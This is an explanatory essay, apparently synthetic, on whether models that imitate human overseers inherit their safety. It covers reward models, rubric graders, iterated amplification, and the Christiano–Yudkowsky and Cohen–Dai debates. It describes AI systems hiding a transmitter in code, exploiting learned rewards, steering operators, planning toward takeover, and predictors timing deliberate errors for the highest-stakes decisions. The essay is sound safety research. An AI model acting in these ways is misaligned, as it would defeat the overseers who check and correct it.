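# How faithfully must a model imitate human overseers for its judgments to inherit their safety?

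## What does it mean to replace a human overseer with a model of one?

Many methods for training and supervising AI systems use a model in place of a human overseer, a person or group whose judgment should keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable. An overseer model is any model that supplies judgments in the overseer's place, which could be anything from a scoring network to a simulated panel of people thinking a question through. Fidelity is how closely the model's judgments match those the overseer would give on the same cases. Developers who use such a model rely on inherited safety, the claim that outcomes the overseer would almost never cause or approve stay almost as rare once the model decides.

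People replace human overseers with models because human judgment is slow and costly, and AI systems make far more decisions than people can check. Software companies have faced this problem early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepts). The company reached that target in the tenth month. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months of the order automated review covered more of the changes than human review did. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a more extreme case, the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of code altogether. The same study warns that overloaded reviewers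 tire and start to skim or skip reviews, so the human a model replaces is not always attentive.

Training makes the shortage of human overseers worse. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns to favor those that earn reward, and it may need thousands of hours of experience to learn a task. Paying a person to watch all of it and assign the rewards would be too expensive.

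### The counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the simplest form of this substitution in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital. People usually distinguish three arrangements: a system that runs without supervision, one that does what a human tells it, and one that a human watches and can override. Christiano added a fourth, in which the system does what it predicts a human would have told it to do if it had asked.

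Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision; otherwise, no one is asked. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of the feedback the person would give if the coin came up heads. The person's actual feedback therefore doesn't affect the decision that prompted it, but it gives the predictor a concrete event to predict and an example to learn from.

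A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a human reviewer about ten times. The reviewer could spend an hour on a decision that the system made in a second. Christiano considered this an advantage over ordinary supervision, since people judge better with time to think. A committee, or in principle a whole electorate, could serve as the reviewer.

Christiano gave two reasons to keep consulting human reviewers. A reviewer whom the system never consults forgets the job, and a weak predictor needs examples. A stronger predictor needs fewer examples. For instance, anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

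Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, compares the scheme with ordinary supervised learning, in which people label a batch of examples, train a system on them and then release it. The released system may meet cases unlike the batch. Under the counterfactual loop, any live decision can become a training example, and the coin is flipped only after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict the coin, the reviewed cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on one set carries over to the other. This guarantee mostly covers common cases. A kind of decision that comes up once in a million would, at Christiano's example rate, reach a human once in a hundred billion decisions.

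He argued that, with a strong predictor, every failure of the system comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made.

The predictor in this scheme is an imitator, a model that acts or answers as a given human would. Developers usually build one by imitation learning, in which they collect examples of what people did in various situations and train the model to do the same in new ones. This practice is common, and *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) gives the examples of object recognition systems, which copy human labellers, and translation systems, which copy human translators. Overseer models differ mainly in how much of the overseer they copy, and most proposals fall into four families.

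### Reward models

A reward model copies the least of an overseer, only a single score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built one from comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

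The reward model assigns a number to every moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If two clips have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both totals changes nothing. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The contractors gave only choices, and the score is whatever best accounts for them. The researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so they did not try to fit every choice.

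A second network chooses the agent's actions and learns to maximise the predicted score, while people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The same method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when it is applied to a language model's answers.

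### AI graders with written principles

An AI grader reaches its verdict by reading rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, had a language model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers in light of them, and trained the model on the rewritten versions. The model then produced two answers to each of many harmful requests, and a grader model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. The researchers used these verdicts, together with human verdicts on helpfulness, to train a preference model (also called a reward model), which supplied the reward for the final round of training.

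So the human contribution on harm shrank from tens of thousands of labels to a page of text and a few worked examples. This changes what fidelity could mean, because a reward model has human choices to match, while a grader has a text and an interpretation of it learned from the rest of its training. Nobody knows how the overseer would have judged a given pair of answers without asking. Bai and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 438 pairs. The larger models were considerably more accurate when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would catch up with preference models trained on human feedback.

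Many graders now work from a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular task. In the formula given in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the grader's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric can be very short. OpenAI gives the example of a bot under orders to reply with exactly one haiku, whatever happens, and a user who asks it for three. The rubric tells the grader that anything other than a single haiku fails. In theory OpenAI's general specification of model behaviour should settle the case on its own, but the company found that grading became more accurate when a person wrote or checked a rubric as well.

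The leading laboratories now train this way. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models from the training of its latest series, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks without an automatic check, the same network produces answers and grades them against rubrics. Training improves both skills together and uses only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human feedback and AI feedback. People are still involved in training later models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution and also mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers.

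Models from one family are also used to train models from another. Researchers at OpenAI have trained a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a grader using the rubric agrees with a reward model's labels. If that reward model was trained on people's choices, the grader is imitating a model that itself imitates people.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Scores and verdicts require an overseer who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and for some questions no single person can. Amplification is a way around this problem in which a human answers a hard question with help from many copies of a model. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of a person defending a collection of servers and routers that is too large for one person to consider all at once. The person splits the job into three sub-questions: what attacks could hit the servers,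 what attacks could hit the routers, and how might the two kinds interact? A copy of the model answers each one, and the person combines the answers. The sub-questions can be split again, down to something as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The combined answer is good but slow to produce. Distillation fixes that by training one model to give in one step the answers that the person and the helpers produced in many. The distilled model then replaces the old helpers, the person takes on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. When the training consists purely of copying the assisted human, the procedure is called imitative amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) writes the assisted human as Amp(M), where M is the model, and defines the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). The model copies whole answers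 from records of assisted people at work, and its output serves as the next round's help. In Hubinger's version the output also serves as oversight, because the assisted human inspects each new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

Even here, people are the bottleneck. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) replaced most of the human work with a "human predictor", a model trained to choose the sub-questions and combine the replies as the expert would. The predictor then generated most of the training data. It needed tens of thousands of examples, whereas learning the full tasks directly from correct answers required tens of millions. The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. However, the tests don't show how faithfully a model can imitate a person, because a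 hand-written program played the human.

If the imitation were perfect, the process would settle into a structure called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered HCH the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. The copies have to pass on smaller questions than they receive, because if every Hugh forwarded the question unchanged, none of them would ever work on it.

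One commenter proposed a finite HCH tree with ten levels, in which each person makes ten queries and thinks for one day. That takes about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. Any system built in practice can only approximate HCH. Hubinger noted that imitative amplification reaches it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

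### Simulated deliberation

The last family tries to copy a long process of thought. An overseer's quick answers reflect their biases and gaps in knowledge, so one might prefer the answer they would reach after months of reading, argument and reconsideration. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes it as the answer someone would give if they had their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, but expresses doubt that the idea is well defined for actual humans.

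A model can predict the conclusion of a human deliberation directly, or it can simulate the steps: the drafts, the objections, the changes of mind. There is little training data for either approach. People can record real deliberations that last hours or weeks, and books and transcripts preserve some of the reasoning behind human decisions, but no one has a record of what a person concluded after a thousand years. Predictions can be tested for moderate lengths of time. In his essay on the counterfactual loop, Christiano suggested recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the AI or a human deciding on the spot had better predicted their conclusion. The output of a simulated deliberation would serve as a considered ruling on contested questions, or on decisions that come too fast for anyone to consider properly.

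### What the judgments are for

How faithful any of these models must be depends on its job. When a grader judges single cases, as OpenAI's does in the haiku example, a wrong verdict affects only that case. People can get a fair estimate of the error rate by re-judging a random sample and counting the disagreements, but this won't give a fair estimate of the harm if the rare errors are the serious ones.

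When a model acts in a loop, however, its judgments affect what it sees next. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei faced a version of this problem with their human predictor, which had to respond to the helpers' answers as the expert would. The helpers kept learning and their answers kept changing, so high agreement with the human on earlier cases was not enough, and the researchers had to keep retraining the predictor.

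A model can also serve as a training target, in which case another system searches for whatever the model scores highly. Optimization pressure is how hard that system searches. An error in the model that would almost never come up by chance can then matter a great deal if the search can find it. In their Atari and robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, and reported that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

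Judgments made for one job are often reused for another. Bai and colleagues used a language model to compare answers in pairs, and the 438 test questions measured how well language models do this. They then trained a preference model on the verdicts and trained the assistant against the preference model's scores. Accuracy on the test questions is evidence of how well a model compares answers, but much weaker evidence of how well its verdicts work for training an assistant.

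## Why would a copy inherit the overseer's safety, and how exact must it be?

The basic argument for inherited safety is that if a system behaves well when a person answers its questions, it will behave equally well when a model gives the answers that the person would have given. No model always gives those answers, so the dispute is about what happens when it gives different ones. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about this at the end of 2015 in the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, and again in 2018, when Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification and Christiano replied point by point.

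### The weak claim and the strong claim

Yudkowsky thought that a safe "genie" might be easier to build than a fully independent AI. A genie carries out limited orders, describes its plans in advance and lets people check them. Christiano asked him to take any genie that is safe with people involved and turn it into a "pseudo-genie", which is the same system run in a counterfactual loop, so it acts on predicted human answers and rarely asks for real ones.

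Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed. His strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if its prediction is "obviously and badly wrong" or the original genie would also have failed.

The weak claim is close to a truism. If the two systems start from the same point and every prediction matches the person's answer, they take the same actions and end up in the same place, so one cannot reach a catastrophe that the other avoids. But the weak claim guarantees nothing after the first mistake, and a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in ten thousand independent judgments. Christiano conceded that even the best predictor makes mistakes, and that the relevance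 of the weak claim was therefore not obvious. The strong claim would be far more useful because it tolerates ordinary mistakes.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, with conditions. One is that the person's answers must not depend on having lived through the earlier questions. A supervisor who has just handled 99 requests remembers them and may have grown suspicious, unlike someone who sees only the hundredth. Another is that removing the person must not give the system new opportunities to steer its operators' responses. He also doubted that the kinds of genie worth building would predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

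Yudkowsky also objected to the clause that mentions the original genie. An AI that searches for proposals its user would approve might find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill them, even if the AI predicted the approval perfectly. A copy can only inherit whatever safety the original arrangement had, and he did not think Christiano had yet described a safe one.

Christiano defended the strong claim by arguing that errors in predicting people lead to failures that "don't look malignant". A pseudo-genie will sometimes guess its user's orders wrongly, but he did not expect it to predict that the user would order something that would foreseeably kill the user. It could avoid that mistake without fully understanding human values. He thought the errors one sophisticated person makes about another would be nowhere near bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He set aside one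 exception, in which the AI makes bizarre predictions because it believes it is in a simulation that a hostile superintelligence is about to take over.

### Ten barrels and a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky's main objection was about who decides that an error is obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, and the human shouts that red is nothing like white.

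The human sees this as a gross error, but the AI reasoned well from what it had. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting the next case from earlier ones, gives red a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, after nine reds in a row. The barrels represent questions of value or philosophy on which a person's earlier answers don't settle the later ones. If "obviously wrong" means obvious to a good reasoner with the same data, the strong claim fails, because the AI can cause a disaster without making any such error. If it means obvious to the human, the claim survives, but the standard is much harder to meet. Yudkowsky thought meeting it in full might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level, and he saw the gap between the two standards as the reason to keep people involved.

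His other objection was that predictions can each be reasonable but together amount to a serious error. Suppose a genie should run ten checks on a plan, and its human supervisor has a 60% chance of missing a given problem on each check. If the misses are independent, the supervisor misses the problem on all ten only 0.6% of the time. A model that predicts the most likely outcome of each check predicts a miss every time. Yudkowsky considered this exact case unlikely because real people tend to miss related things together, in which case the original genie would fail too. He worried more about a general version, in which a person makes some important remark in at least one of every 100 rounds of instructions. A model could reasonably predict that the remark won't appear in each individual round and so leave it out of all 100, which would be catastrophic.

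If a person makes the remark with a probability of 1% in each round, independently, the chance that it never comes up in 100 rounds is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So even the real human omits it in about 37% of runs. A model that samples, giving each answer as often as the person would, omits it at the same rate, but a model that always gives the likeliest answer omits it in every run.

| Source of the answers | Rounds that match a real person's answer | Runs of 100 rounds without the remark |
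|---|---|---|
| Model that always gives the likeliest answer | 99% | 100% |
| Model that makes the remark 0.5% of the time | 98.5% | 61% |
| Model that makes the remark 1% of the time, as the person does | 98% | 37% |

The model that best matches the person round by round, with a score of 99%, performs worst over a whole run. It scores that high because it never makes a remark in a round where the person happened to say nothing.

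Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that real people keep track of what they have said. Someone who has said nothing for 99 rounds may be almost certain to speak in the hundredth, so the person hardly ever fails. A model that samples at a flat 1% each round would still fail 37% of the time. To avoid these extra failures, it must sample from the right distribution given everything said so far, which makes it produce whole runs with the same frequencies as the person. Yudkowsky answered that a model with patchy knowledge of the person might well miss the dependence on history, and that in practice there may be no last round, only a slow decline over a million rounds. Sampling doesn't help with the barrels, because there the model has learned the wrong distribution.

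Yudkowsky suspected that a difference in temperament was behind their disagreement. He compared building a safe superintelligence to building a space shuttle, where one rubber seal at the wrong temperature can destroy the craft, and guessed that Christiano did not share his sense that small structural faults add up to disaster. Christiano accepted that they disagreed about the odds, but attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research.

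### X and only X

In 2018 Yudkowsky described a problem he expected with ordinary reinforcement learning, which he called "X-and-only-X". Developers can often test whether an output has some property X, but they want an output made to achieve X and nothing else, which is much harder to test.

Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program on scrambled cubes, count the moves and reward the AI that wrote it accordingly. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that emits mobile phone signals, sending messages to the outside world. It would still solve every cube, so the AI would receive full reward. Developers could add a test for radio signals, but they can't write tests for harmful behavior that nobody has thought of. He expected this problem to slow down careful teams in particular, because a careless team can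 train the AI using only the test of how well its program solves cubes.

An exact imitation of a human programmer would avoid the problem. If the programmer would hide a transmitter in a program at most one time in a billion, so would the imitation. The same is true of every other property of the output, including those no one can detect or has imagined. No list of tests provides this protection. Yudkowsky said this was why Christiano's work continued to excite him, and he named Christiano as someone he would be fairly comfortable seeing copied.

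However, the protection comes from the imitation being exact. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not tell how quickly the protection faded as the imitation became less exact, and that this depended on the kind of inexactness.

### Three kinds of inexactness

In one kind, the imitator's output, such as text or code, differs from the human's in only a few places. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if something clever chooses those differences. Deleting "not" from "do not open the valve" reverses the instruction, and changing a few characters in a long program can open a security hole.

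Another kind of inexact copy is the same person made slightly less able. Yudkowsky's example was an agent that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, he thought they would have a pretty good guarantee, since a slightly duller Christiano would write worse programs but would not start hiding transmitters in them.

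Imitators don't usually err this way. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then both were asked new questions, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. Accuracy was based on the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 74.8%, the same language model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.20. The twins varied less than the people they copied, relied on stereotypes, and were more rational, so they resembled a generic, idealised respondent. These twins worked from a prompt and answered survey questions, so the result is weak evidence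 about a model trained at length on one overseer's judgments. But it does show that a model can get a respectable accuracy score with almost no information about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which used personality questionnaires, likewise found that many models with a low average error were giving answers typical of the population.

The last kind is an imitation that a human examiner can't tell from the real person. Yudkowsky thought this standard gave no guarantee against harms that a human can't detect, which include most of the harms he was worried about. The examiner would pass the Rubik's Cube program even with its transmitter. Language models have since reached this standard in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators talked to a person and a machine and decided which was which. They could not reliably pick out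 the person when GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Without those instructions, the same two models did not reliably pass. If a change of prompt can decide whether a model seems human, seeming human is weak evidence of how it would behave in cases the interrogators never raised.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. In his view, systems become hostile to human interests when some optimization pressure pushes them that way, not just because they are inaccurate. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He was aiming for a slightly duller version of himself, or even a much duller one. Such imitators would "mess up all over the place", but their mistakes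 would make them less competent without making them unsafe.

To get there, Christiano needed two further things, both of which he called hard. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter agent judges a weaker one's output and can also see how the weaker agent produced it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why being smarter is not enough. If the overseer's reward is a good estimate of an output's true value, relative to what the weaker agent knows, then the weaker agent does best by producing valuable outputs. But the weaker agent may know something about its own work that the overseer doesn't. For example, a brilliant editor may not notice that a mediocre writer copied a paragraph from an obscure book. Christiano suggested giving the overseer access to the agent's reasoning, for example by training a second model that shares the agent's internal parameters and explains its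 choices.

The second was training for the worst case. Ordinary training improves average performance, but an agent that does very well on average may still do something terrible on one input in a billion. In a February 2018 essay, Christiano discussed three remedies. Adversarial training uses another system to search for inputs that cause catastrophes, then trains the agent on them. Verification means trying to prove that no such input exists. Transparency means looking inside the model to see what would make it fail.

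Christiano himself said that none of these remedies was close to sufficient. If finding the Nth failure through adversarial training takes 2ᴺ seconds, the twentieth takes 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, while the world may come across either at any time. Verification needs a precise statement of what counts as a catastrophe, and nobody has one. He was more hopeful about transparency, because training only makes a part of the model intelligent if that part does something during training. Any machinery capable of intelligent harm should therefore be active at some point when people can inspect it. Whether an imitator could develop such machinery while appearing faithful is a separate question. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 project by Redwood Research, tried adversarial training on a small scale. The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations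 that described injuries, and built tools to help people find examples that slipped through. A search like this can remove the failures it finds, but it can't show that none are left.

Both men thought exact imitation would be safe and that nobody was likely to achieve it in time. They disagreed about whether an inexact imitation could be safe for some other reason. Christiano wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

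### The cost of exact imitation

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Beating Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier than copying his play so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. The imitator needs all the original's abilities in addition to its own. An AI that could imitate a human exactly would therefore have to be superhuman. By the time such an AI existed, dangerous AI would have been possible for a while, and the imitator's developers would have to rely on a powerful system they did not yet know how to trust.

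After the arrival of large language models, Yudkowsky (2023) returned to the point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, with the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factorise, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, a person can make a slip without effort, but predicting which slip they will make requires detailed knowledge of that person.

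Christiano accepted that perfect prediction was much harder than being human, but thought this didn't show much about models that are nowhere near perfect. He compared it to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time is easy. In the same thread, the researcher Jan Kulveit added that a mind with limited resources wouldn't bother to predict people's random errors, any more than it would try to predict lottery numbers. This seems right, so the relevant question is how hard it is to reach the fidelity that safety requires, which could be far below perfection.

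Chess computers can beat the best human players but still often fail to predict human moves. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used one neural network design both to play well and to predict human moves. The design added more than 100 points to the rating of a leading chess engine, which went on to win tournaments against Stockfish, long the strongest engine. Trained to predict human moves, the same design was right 57.1% of the time, a record, up from about 52% for the first such system in 2020. Predicting the moves of a particular player is harder still. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an early method of adapting a predictor to one player gained four or five percentage points but needed at least 5,000 of that player's games, though a later method needs only about 20. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific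 Chess Behaviors* (2026), adapting a predictor to particular players raised its average accuracy by 0.5%.

These figures overstate the gap somewhat. If a player chooses their favourite move in a position 60% of the time, even a perfect model of them can predict their choice there only 60% of the time. Researchers also worked on winning at chess for decades before many of them tried to imitate ordinary players. Still, superhuman play has clearly not led to exact imitation.

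In 2019, two researchers, Michael Cohen and Wei Dai, debated at length whether a safe imitation would arrive later than dangerous AI. Cohen proposed recording households of people as they worked at a computer, training a model to act as they did, and running many fast copies to help prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Dai objected that "human imitations that are accurate enough to be safe" were a much smaller target than human-level AI and required more specialised data. A reward-driven AI needs to model people only in as much detail as its task requires, but an imitator has to get their values right, along with many quirks that may not matter, because nobody knows which parts of a mind it can safely copy imprecisely.

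Cohen replied that an AI can't take over the world without understanding how people would plan and respond. If learning to predict people takes $h$ training steps, learning to take over takes $h + d$, where $d$ is the number of steps needed to learn everything else, so a careful team with equal resources would finish its imitator first. An imitator also only has to predict what people do in situations they actually face, whereas a planner has to consider how they would react to plans it never carries out. He thought moderate errors about values would not be disastrous, since a model of a person as indifferent to human life would be extremely inaccurate.

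Dai's objection is, in effect, that the attacker doesn't need all of $h$. A hostile AI may only need to know that people will oppose it, which takes a much cruder model of them than a safe imitator requires. He pointed out that reward-driven systems had reached human level in multiplayer games before imitators did. Cohen thought this was a special case, because such systems can use their own behaviour as a model of the other players. The evidence from digital twins and chess supports Dai's narrower point that general ability can arrive well before a faithful copy of a particular person, but it doesn't settle how good a model of people an AI would need to overpower them. Dai also argued that developers of reward-driven AI could start with profitable work that requires little understanding of people, and spend the proceeds on more computing power while the imitators were still in training.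 Cohen called this a good point.

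## Could a convincing imitation have aims of its own?

Imitation learning rewards a model for giving the answers a person would give, however it arrives at them. Suppose a bank replaces a compliance officer with a model that agrees with her on all but one payment in a million. The model's accuracy is the same whether the exception is a random slip on a small payment or a huge transfer that some process inside the model had its own reason to approve.

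A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal. People plan, so a good imitator of people probably has to be one to some extent. The worry is that the imitator's goal differs from the person's, and that the difference shows only when the stakes are high.

### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen, who debated Dai in 2019, and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that advanced imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a real person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. They think anyone who predicts otherwise has to justify every step of the prediction. They are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term,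 because developers train those to be as competent as possible.

The argument is less reassuring about overseer models. A takeover would be very unlike human behavior, but real overseers often give wrong approvals, so an overseer model could do serious harm with an answer that looks perfectly human. The argument also doesn't cover the many graders that developers train with reinforcement learning.

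Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. In the "attention director" argument, a predictor seizes resources to improve its predictions. In "character destiny", it comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence. In "rational subroutine", it contains a dangerous planner because it has to simulate human planning. The other three arguments come from David Krueger, Christiano, and Hubinger and his colleagues.

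### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) assumes that a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations will learn roughly the process behind human decisions, which includes planning. Because it won't learn this process exactly, it may plan towards the wrong goal, and planners with very different goals can all find it useful to gain resources and control. Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who wants only a limited amount of something. The model might learn the planning but not the limit, because a planner without limits is simpler to describe.

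He was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that mistakes in imitating a person may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model to solutions that don't involve planning.

Cohen and Krueger discussed the argument online in 2019. Cohen considered a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, keeping a list of hypotheses and shifting probability towards those that fit the data. For every goal, the list includes the hypothesis that the human is a superhuman planner pursuing it. But such a planner would do things like take over the world, and the recorded humans don't, so the data should eliminate all these hypotheses almost immediately. The hypothesis of a human-like planner with a slightly wrong goal might survive, but Cohen didn't consider that an existential danger.

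Krueger called this "a very good argument" and said he was still working out how decisive it was. He replied that a neural network doesn't learn by crossing hypotheses off a list. He pictured its training as a series of "aha" moments mixed with the memorisation of awkward cases. A network might first discover planning in general, then pass through a dangerous stage before learning that people plan over short periods, use rules of thumb and give up early.

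Cohen and Hutter later added that a predictor has to account for its whole dataset. If most of the recorded actions are recognisably human, then "people act like people, except in these three situations, where they act optimally" is a clumsy explanation. They also considered whether training might produce a network that plans without limit because such planning is only a small change away from human planning. They argued that if human planning explains the data better and is that close, training will probably find it.

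Training can correct an unlimited planner only if the data include cases where it would behave differently from a person. If both are told to find a cheap flight, both may start by opening a price comparison site, so the records must also show the person giving up after half an hour. The dangerous stage of training matters most if the network is already making decisions. A developer who trains on old records can keep a half-trained network switched off, but in Christiano's counterfactual loop the model makes live decisions while it learns.

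### Predictions from another universe

When Christiano defended pseudo-genies, he set aside one exception, an AI that believes it is in a hostile simulation. This exception comes from an argument he published in 2016 about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program $n$ bits long a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that get the data wrong drop out, and the rest determine the next prediction.

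Some short programs simulate entire universes. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that people elsewhere use this kind of predictor for important decisions. They could make their universe output data that matches, say, the recorded judgments of a human overseer. The program that simulates them would predict the overseer's judgments correctly for years, until the beings inserted a false judgment that served their interests. They would not need to contact anyone, because the predictor itself runs the program that simulates them.

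Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to guess which data to output. If the beings choose at random from all the "important and exploitable" worlds, a program could make that choice directly without them, which should make it shorter and give it more weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the story with the beings were the simpler one, we should believe it about our own lives too.

In online comments, Christiano gave two reasons the beings could still win. First, a program without them needs an explicit definition of "important", which could take many bits, whereas beings who want influence will look for important decisions anyway. Second, a program without them has to specify which physical events to read as data, such as the magnetic state of one particular hard drive on Earth. The beings can write their data wherever takes the fewest bits to specify, and in many places at once. In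 Christiano's made-up example, one in $2^{1000}$ ways of reading a universe picks out a given camera and one in $2^{600}$ picks out the universe's highest-energy events, so beings who control those events have an advantage of 400 bits.

Cohen answered that nobody inside a universe can find out which events the program reads, so the beings' guesses would be no better than chance, however clever they were. Christiano thought the beings could cover many possibilities, and the two never settled the matter.

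Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, partly changed his mind in 2025. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he explains that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts. It also considers hypotheses in which its data come from elsewhere, such as the inside of a star. A hypothesis with beings who care about decision makers narrows the source to inhabited planets, which gives it an advantage. But Wyeth adds that the beings' universe would need simple laws, intelligent life that appears fairly quickly, a great deal of computing power, and inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes. He guesses that the argument fails in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so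 beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does.

A neural network has far too little computing power to simulate a universe, so the threat to real overseer models seems remote. A discussion under Wyeth's post is more relevant to them. One commenter cited a theorem that limits the total error of this kind of predictor. Over its whole life, it loses at most $K$ bits of accuracy compared with any competing program that is $K$ bits long. Another replied that a predictor with its own goals could stay within that limit and choose when to be wrong. A predictor loses about 20 bits when it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to what a person actually does. A limit of 1,000 bits therefore allows 50 such errors, and the theorem doesn't prevent them from falling on the 50 most important decisions.

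### The price of an honest model

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has made a related argument that doesn't depend on other universes. A Bayesian imitator normally converges on exact imitation only if the true human policy is among the hypotheses it can represent, a condition called realizability. Today's networks are too small to contain a brain. Larger ones might, but a brain takes so many bits to describe that a faithful model of one would start with a very low probability.

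A competing hypothesis could be an agent that reasons about the world better than the training process does. It could work out many facts about human brains, for example from their evolutionary history, and so take fewer bits to specify. In principle, such a hypothesis needn't be an agent, but Kosoy's theoretical work suggests that reasoning this well can't be fully separated from pursuing goals.

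If $K_h$ and $K_a$ are the lengths in bits of the honest model and the agent, the odds in favour of the agent after seeing the data are

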